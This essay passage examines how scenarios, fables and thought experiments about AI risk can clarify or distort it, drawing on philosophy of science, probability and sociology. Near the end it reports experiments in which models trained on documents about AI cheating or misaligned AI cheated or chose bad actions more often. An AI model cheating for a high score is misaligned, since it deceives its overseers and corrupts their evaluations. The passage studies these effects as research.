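Kokotajlo also explained "scenario scrutiny" in the Lawfare interview, which means testing a policy proposal by writing out, step by step, how it would unfold. Lifland told Filan that many people have called for treaties or a moratorium on AI, and some have drafted them. Writing a scenario, he said, forces the writer to decide what all the rules would be and what each government and company would try to do about them.

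Writing out a policy proposal as a dated scenario can reveal what it lacks. Suppose the proposal is that two countries should ban training any AI with more than a certain amount of computing power. In the scenario, the two governments might sign in January. In March, inspectors arrive to count the chips and find that nobody has a list of those sold before the treaty. In June, a laboratory discovers how to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing power, which puts it under the limit. In September, one side accuses the other of using this discovery, and the treaty does not say who decides. The author now knows that the proposal needs a register of old chips, a limit that can fall over time and a way to settle disputes.

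The exercise can be useful even if none of these events is likely. A treaty that would collapse if the laboratory made its discovery needs fixing even if the discovery has only a one in five chance. So the objection that a long story is improbable is much weaker against this exercise than against a forecast.

The method works badly when the author is fond of the proposal. Someone who wants a treaty to succeed can write a story in which the inspectors find every chip and the rival government keeps its word, and the plan will look sound because the story never tested it. Kokotajlo's team had trouble finding believable politics for the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, which shows scrutiny working as it should. They told readers that the ending they published was not a recommendation.

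The method would work better still if opponents of a plan wrote some of the scenarios. A Chinese official could write the Chinese government's moves in *AI 2040*, and a company that dislikes the treaty could describe how it would get around the rules. *AI 2027* tried to encourage something similar by offering thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. Lifland found the entries less exciting than the team had hoped, and he was disappointed that so much attention had produced so little work of this kind.

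## When a story clarifies a risk and when it distorts one

An author who writes out a treaty as a dated scenario may discover that the treaty needs a register of old chips, even though the inspectors who look for it in the story are invented. Philosophers of science have long disagreed about how people can learn from events that never happened. Their answers matter for fables about owls too, because someone who knows where a story's lesson comes from knows what to check.

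### Arguments in disguise

Norton argues in *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism* that a thought experiment is an ordinary argument told vividly. In his view, thinking alone cannot produce facts about nature, so a thought experiment can only rework what people already know. The author states some of the premises, and readers supply the rest without noticing. If Norton is right, an imagined case can go wrong only through a false premise or a faulty step in reasoning.

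He tests this on pairs of thought experiments that lead to opposite conclusions. In one, a helicopter rotor pushes a mass *m* of air downwards each second at speed *v*, which produces a lift of *mv*. Doubling the rotor's radius makes it sweep four times the area. If it also turns half as fast, the air moves at *v*/2, so the rotor shifts 2*m* of air each second and the lift is 2*m* × *v*/2, which is still *mv*. Endless doublings lead to an infinitely large rotor that holds up the helicopter without turning. In the other, a small rotor stands still and lifts nothing. Doubling its size makes no difference, so an infinitely large rotor at rest lifts nothing either. At least one of the stories must contain a mistake, and a likely one is the assumption that whatever is true of every finite rotor is true of an infinite one.

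Norton (2004), in *On Thought Experiments*, finds a false premise in another case. A rod cut from a metal plate exactly fits the slot it left. According to special relativity, moving objects shrink in their direction of travel. When the rod flies towards the slot at an angle, an observer on the plate sees a shortened rod pass through easily. An observer on the rod sees a shortened slot that seems too small for the rod. Someone might conclude that nothing really shrinks. Norton writes this reasoning out in numbered steps and finds that it wrongly assumes the two views are the same except that rod and slot have changed places. A rod and slot that are parallel in one view are tilted in the other, and the tilted rod gets through.

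The same treatment helps with stories about AI. Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares never set out their premises cleanly, but a reader can do it for them. With an asterisk for the unstated premise, the fable about enslaved dragons becomes:

1. Grown dragons will be able to kill their masters.
2. Grown dragons will want to kill them.
3. \*Nothing the masters learn from young dragons will change that.
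4. Therefore the masters will die, however slowly the dragons grow up.

Barnett and colleagues answer with their own story, in which people engineer cleverer children over many generations. The descendants could eventually overpower everyone else, but people would have many chances along the way to notice and correct problems. Like Norton's rotors, the two stories support opposite conclusions, and comparing them shows where the disagreement lies. The engineered children grow up among ordinary people and presumably share most of their motives, so lessons from one generation should hold for the next, whereas the dragons share none of their masters' motives. Researchers can at least partly test whether lessons from weak AI systems also hold for stronger ones.

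People who argue without stories leave premises out too. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to analyze the arguments for 1,943 conclusions that guests reached on Lex Fridman's interview podcast. In 76% of cases, the argument needed at least one premise the speaker had not stated. Speakers stated more than 90% of their facts and forecasts but left about a third of their causal claims unstated. These figures depend on the models' guesses at what a coherent speaker must have meant, though two people checked the results for a sample of thirty speakers.

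The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compared keeping a superintelligence safe forever to building a perpetual motion machine. The comparison relies on an unstated premise, that nobody has ever kept a complex program free of bugs indefinitely. A listener can accept that premise and still ask whether safety requires a program with no bugs, but that question is easy to overlook while thinking about perpetual motion.

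### What a bare argument might leave out

Some philosophers think Norton's rewriting loses something. Their favourite example is Galileo's reply to Aristotle's followers, who believed that heavy bodies fall faster than light ones. On their view, if you tie a light stone to a heavy one, the light stone should slow the heavy one, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should also fall faster. The contradiction disappears if all stones fall at the same speed.

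In *Galileo and the indispensability of scientific thought experiment*, Gendler (1998) argues that reasoning about a particular case can justify a conclusion that a straightforward argument from the same information could not. A stubborn Aristotelian can escape the bare argument by saying, for instance, that two stones tied together are neither quite one body nor quite two, so the rule that heavier bodies fall faster doesn't apply to them. Someone who pictures the stones falling finds it absurd that a piece of string could matter so much.

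In *Thought Experiments Rethought—and Reperceived* (2004), Gendler compares forming a mental picture to making an observation. A person wondering whether a sofa will go round a bend in the stairs may find out by picturing it turning, without any measurements to reason from. Gendler accepts that this method is fallible, but thinks it is reliable enough in some settings to justify a belief.

Norton replies that plain arguments have changed people's basic ideas just as thoroughly. Bertrand Russell asked whether the set of all sets that are not members of themselves is a member of itself. Either answer leads to a contradiction, so mathematicians had to give up their old idea of a set. Norton agrees with Gendler that thought experiments expose gaps in people's concepts, but he sees no reason to deny that they are arguments.

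Even if Gendler is right, her defence applies to some stories about risk better than others. People can picture the sofa correctly because they have often seen furniture moved. They have also seen plenty of frightened officials, so a writer who imagines one covering up a laboratory leak is drawing on real experience. Nobody has watched a superintelligence form a plan, so people who try to picture that have to borrow from animals, other people and films.

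The philosopher Catherine Elgin explains how a false picture can still teach something true. A paint sample card shows the colour a wall will have, but not the wall's size. Elgin calls this exemplification. A model or story likewise highlights some features it shares with the real thing and may differ freely in the rest, so on her account talking sparrows don't undermine the sparrow fable. But fables, unlike paint cards, have no well-known convention about which features to look at. Some readers probably noticed the owl's claws, although Bostrom meant them to notice the order in which the sparrows do things.

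Elgin also regards works of fiction as elaborate thought experiments. In *Thought Experiments, Fictions, and Irrelevant Details*, Borstner and Todorović reject this, partly because they think the analogy between experiments and fictions fails. They also point to experiments that cast doubt on people's judgements about imagined cases. In 2012, for example, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported that even professional philosophers judged some moral dilemmas differently depending on which they read first.

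Fisher's *In defence of fictional examples* argues that philosophers can sometimes benefit from taking an example from a novel or film rather than inventing one. One likely benefit is that the example wasn't designed to support the philosopher's conclusion. Bostrom could shape every part of his dragon to suit his argument, whereas Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein* without recombinant DNA in mind.

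Shaping a story to fit can also be useful. People often accept a bad thing only because it has always been there, and a fable moves it somewhere unfamiliar, where they have to judge it afresh. In 2006, Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a way to do this without a fable, which they called the reversal test. Someone who thinks longer lives would be bad has to say whether shorter ones would be good. If she thinks both changes would be bad, she has to explain why the present length is about right. She may be able to, since people have built careers, families and pensions around lives of roughly 80 years. Like the dragon fable, the test makes her give a reason but doesn't show that her reason is wrong.

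### Intuition pumps and fictional evidence

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett trusted such reactions less. In 1980 he coined the term "intuition pump" for a thought experiment that brings people to a firm judgement without giving them an argument they can check. He was criticising John Searle's story of a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Searle concluded from the story that a computer does not understand a language merely by running a program. Dennett objected that readers picture a man with a few slips of paper, whereas a program able to hold a conversation would be so enormously complicated that nobody should trust a quick intuition about it.

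Dennett wrote many intuition pumps himself and thought good ones were valuable. His advice, which he credited to Douglas Hofstadter, was to "turn the knobs" by changing the story's details and seeing whether the judgement stays the same. Norton makes a related point about Newton's thought experiment with water in a spinning bucket. Whether the bucket is wood or leather makes no difference to the argument, so if a reader changed her mind on learning that it was leather, something other than the argument would be persuading her.

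Yudkowsky himself warned about stories in 2007, the same year he published his parable about the burning building. When he brought up advanced AI, people often answered with *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. They talked as if the films' events had happened on another planet and might happen again here, though they didn't believe the films were prophecies. Yudkowsky called this "generalizing from fictional evidence".

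Yudkowsky had caught himself treating fiction as evidence. Someone had argued that connecting brains to computers would not make people much cleverer, and cited a character in a novel by Vernor Vinge. Yudkowsky answered indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware. Then he remembered that the character was fictional, and that Vinge could have made him as clever or as dull as the plot required.

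Yudkowsky also objected to the form of stories. A forecaster can give one outcome a 60% chance and another 40%, but a novelist has to choose one and then add more details. Suppose a story has 20 independent details, each with a 50% chance of being true. The chance that all are true is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. People who begin by asking whether the story will come true haven't asked why they should consider that future rather than the million or so others.

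In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) is hostile to most people who study existential risk, but he agrees with Yudkowsky about science fiction. He thinks it can supply metaphors for thought experiments but not valid forecasts, because it is drama written for a popular audience.

Yudkowsky can write parables without contradicting himself as long as he uses them to show what could happen or to explain an idea. His parable of the wish-granting pump explains an idea, but it isn't evidence of how any real machine will respond to requests.

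### Improbable stories and probable outcomes

Marcus and Pearl criticised the storytelling in *AI 2027*, but probability can show more exactly when a detailed scenario misleads. By the conjunction rule, several events together are never more probable than any one of them alone. People who judge otherwise commit the conjunction fallacy.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that experts also commit the conjunction fallacy, which is judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. In 1982 they questioned professional forecasters at a congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would completely suspend relations that year. The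 first group's average estimate was 0.14%, and the second group's was 0.47%.

Every future with both an invasion and a suspension includes a suspension, so these averages cannot both be right. The rule does not show which one is wrong. The forecasters who read about Poland may have set their number too high because the plot was convincing. Or the others may have set theirs too low because they had not thought of anything that would make the two governments break off relations. In that case the story helped, and the right response was to raise the estimate for a suspension of any kind to at least 0.47%. A story distorts a risk when it makes its own plot seem more likely than the general outcome, and it can clarify one by reminding people of a cause they had overlooked.

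Long scenarios make the problem worse. Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. Each step seems safe to assume, but the chance of the whole story is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A reader who accepts every step may end up believing a story that is more likely false than true.

Suppose there are twenty different ways for people to lose control of an AI system, each with a 1% chance, and that at most one can occur. The chance that one of them happens is 20 × 1%, or 20%. If they were independent and could occur together, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. A story about any one of them is 99% likely to be false, but it illustrates a kind of outcome that has a 20% chance of happening. Similarly, a novelist who describes the flight number, weather and faulty part in the next fatal airline crash will almost certainly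 get them wrong, even though there will almost certainly be another crash.

Both calculations are easy to abuse. A sceptic can split any outcome into ten steps, give each a 70% chance, and conclude that the outcome has less than a 3% chance. This is valid only if each 70% assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and people find it hard to estimate chances that way. Steps often share a cause. Suppose half of all companies are careless and half are careful. A bad step happens 98% of the time at a careless company and 82% of the time at a careful one, which averages 90%. The chance of ten bad steps in a row is then about 82% at a careless company and 14% at a careful one. These average 48%, well above the 35% that comes from multiplying ten 90% chances together.

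A worried writer can cheat in the other direction, inflating the total risk by listing more and more paths to disaster. Tversky and Derek Koehler reported in 1994 that people estimated, on average, that 58% of American deaths had natural causes. Separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes added up to 73%. An author who gives twenty disaster stories a 1% chance each might likewise have said 5% if asked only about disaster in general, so the total is only as reliable as the evidence for each 1%.

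### Who gains from the telling

Sociologists ask what such stories do for the people who tell them. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on AI as a threat to human existence. They found bold claims with little support and many descriptions of AI as if it were a person. The papers rarely discussed the power of large technology companies or the data centres and institutions that a dangerous AI would depend on.

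Bareis and colleagues believe that these stories already shape policy. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about human extinction from AI in a speech to the European Parliament. An advocacy group that had organised the warning also helped draft a California bill that would have made AI companies test their models, but the governor vetoed it. These examples show that the warnings reached politicians, but they are weaker evidence that politicians neglected something else as a result. The 81 papers can't show that either. The search for papers also ended in September 2024, so it missed two years of experiments on newer models.

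Simeone (2022), in *Unknown Future, Repeated Present*, sees a bias in the form of the stories. She contrasts Bostrom, who writes about a machine that might strike suddenly, with the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi, who wants more attention for the misery people already suffer. She borrows the term "slow violence" from Rob Nixon, who studies environmental writing, for harm that builds up gradually and out of sight, such as pollution in a poor country. A sudden strike makes a better plot than gradual harm, so storytellers will tend to choose it.

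Pesticides can build up in animals for years, but Rachel Carson's fable sets all the damage in a single spring. This made a slow harm visible but also made it look faster than it usually was. Hoes and Gilardi found no reliable sign that headlines about extinction from AI distract individuals from its present harms, but they did not study editors or legislators.

The other concern is that stories about AI can attract investment and help sell products. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, describes promises about AGI as "sociotechnical fictions", which people do not recognise as fiction because they come from scientists and engineers. He argues that these promises keep attracting investment because they concern a future too distant and vague for anyone to check. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that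 warnings can also help sell AI, because they imply that a system powerful enough to wipe out civilisation can handle office email.

This is a reason to discount what a company says about its own product. Suppose a company had an 80% chance of warning of disaster whether or not the danger was real, because warnings impress investors. Its warning would then give no information about the danger, which would be as likely as it was before, and anyone who wanted to know would have to look at other evidence. Serazio accepts this, writing that the risks can be real even if talking about them is also good advertising.

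The argument from self-interest is weaker against people who lose something by speaking out. Serazio counts Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning, as part of the sales pitch whether he intended it or not. Coxon's post may have made AI look powerful, but his resignation is fairly good evidence that he believed his warning. It doesn't show that the warning was correct.

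People who tell optimistic stories about technology have interests too. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares a text by MIRI with a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen and a statement by a research institute that studies AI's present harms. Andreessen, whose firm profits when technology companies grow, promises abundance if governments stay out of the way, and he associates his critics with *Frankenstein* and the *Terminator*. Oldenburg and Papyshev think each group presents the future as more fixed than it is, and so narrows what governments consider. In their reading, MIRI's story leads to central control, Andreessen's leads to no regulation, and some critics of present harms come to see reform as futile. Because the paper examines only one text per group, it can describe this pattern but not measure its effect on any government.

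Tracing the interests behind an argument also doesn't replace reading it. Grba writes that Bostrom describes how a superintelligence might take over but not how it would arise. Simeone, who is also critical of Bostrom, notes however that Bostrom spends many pages on how it might arise gradually.

### Stories that change what they describe

Unlike a prediction of an eclipse, a prediction about people can affect the outcome, because people may hear it. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank whose customers hear a rumour that it is about to fail. They rush to withdraw their money, and it fails. He called this a self-fulfilling prophecy.

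Citrini's memo may have had a small effect of this kind on the companies it named, since frightened traders can lower a company's share price by selling. But a memo can't make an AI system good enough to replace a company's staff.

A warning can also prevent what it describes. Before 1 January 2000, companies and governments spent huge sums repairing programs that stored years as two digits, and very little went wrong. The warnings may have prevented failures or exaggerated the risk. Countries that had done much less also had few serious failures, which suggests some exaggeration but doesn't show that the repairs were useless. When a frightening scenario about AI doesn't come true, its writers and their critics will be able to disagree in the same way about whether it helped prevent the harm.

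A story about an AI race may cause a real one. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, researchers at Cambridge, warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could make governments cut corners on safety even if no race was under way. Suppose a government values the outcome at 10 if both it and a rival develop AI slowly, 8 if it races alone, 6 if both race, and 0 if only the rival races. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that the rival will go slowly, going slowly is worth 8 on average (0.8 × 10) and racing is worth 7.6 (0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6). If a gripping scenario lowers that estimate to 70%, going slowly is worth 7 and racing 7.4. The government then races, which gives its rival a good reason to race too.

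A story's effect depends on how each government ranks the possible outcomes. A government that would rather race alone than have both sides go slowly will race whatever it reads. If the rival is already racing, a story that depicts a race is accurate. But when both governments would prefer that both go slowly, a writer who treats the race as inevitable does more harm than one who gets a date wrong. A scenario could also show how each side might check on the other. This could raise each side's confidence that the other will go slowly above 75%, the point at which going slowly becomes the better choice in this example.

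Stories about AI can also affect AI systems, because companies train language models on enormous amounts of text, including science fiction and essays about machines that deceive their makers. Finn (2026) asserts in *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence* that stories about what AI might be shape what it becomes. He mentions that chatbots take on different characters when users ask them to, and that Anthropic has trained some models on stories about AI assistants giving sound advice in difficult situations. Neither fact shows that stories about hostile AI make a model hostile.

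Experiments give better evidence. In 2025 Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on invented documents saying that Claude often cheats to get a high score. The model became more likely to cheat, even though the documents contained no demonstrations of cheating. Ordinary further training removed the most extreme behaviour. In January 2026 Cameron Tice and colleagues reported training small language models from scratch with different amounts of text about good and bad AI. The models chose bad actions more often when they were trained on more text about misaligned AI, while adding text about well-behaved AI cut the rate of bad choices from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

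Both groups used large numbers of documents written for their experiments, so their results do not show how much *The Terminator* matters among the trillions of words in a training set. Tice and colleagues also used models far smaller than the ones companies sell. Still, the effect is real enough for developers to take seriously. They can leave such texts out of the training data or add stories in which the machine behaves well. Either remedy is better than asking novelists to stop publishing warnings, which would deprive human readers of them too.

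### Testing the sparrows

All this suggests some questions to ask about any story that someone offers as a reason to fear or welcome a technology.

1. Mapping: what does each part of the story stand for, and which differences matter to the conclusion?
2. Changed detail: does your reaction change when you alter something the argument does not need, or stay the same when you remove something it does need?
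3. Opposite story: can someone tell an equally believable story with the opposite moral, and what fact would decide between them?
4. Stated probability: how likely does the author think this plot is, and how likely is the general kind of outcome?
5. Separate evidence: what reasons remain if you take the story away?

Bostrom's fable of the sparrows maps fairly well onto the risk from advanced AI. The flock stands for humanity, the owl for a superintelligence, and taming for the ability to control it. In both cases, someone wants a helper that could become stronger than they are. But the sparrows have to take whatever hatches from the egg, while engineers can shape an AI system as they build it, which could make control easier. The fable also has only one flock, so it leaves out the possibility that another flock could raise an owl nearby even if the cautious sparrows held back.

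The fable's argument holds up better under some changes to its details than others. If the owl were a swan, which is much bigger than the sparrows but doesn't eat them, the argument would survive, because an animal that size could wreck nests without meaning any harm. Many readers would probably find this version less alarming, which suggests that some of the story's force comes from the owl's diet. But if the sparrows could raise a series of owls, each slightly larger than the last, the elder's plan to get an owl first and learn to tame it afterwards would look much more sensible. The fable therefore depends on the sparrows having little chance to practise, a condition that readers may accept without noticing.

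An opposite story is easy to write. The sparrows want an owl partly to watch out for the neighbourhood cat. Suppose they spend ten years studying how to tame owls, and the cat eats a few chicks every spring until hardly any sparrows are left. Bostrom himself wanted superintelligence soon in 2003, partly for protection against other dangers. To choose between the stories, someone would have to find out how dangerous the cat is, how dangerous an untamed owl is, and how much the sparrows can learn in a year, and the fable doesn't help with any of these.

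Bostrom gives no probability, but he leaves the ending open, so he does not present one improbable plot as the future. His advice can be sound even if the owl would probably turn out friendly. If a year's delay means losing 2% of the flock, and an untamed owl would kill every member, another year of study is worthwhile whenever it lowers the chance of that disaster by more than two percentage points. Scronkfinkle could still be wrong to ask for more time if the studies are making no progress.

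The fable contains no evidence, and Bostrom gives his reasons in the chapters that follow. A reader who stops after the sparrows has a good question about what to do first but no reason to think that owls are hard to tame. Koçak and colleagues found that people who disagree about AI and extinction differ mostly over causes and forecasts, and seldom over present facts. The most useful evidence to add to the fable would therefore be about causes, such as experiments testing whether a method that controls one model still works on a more capable one.
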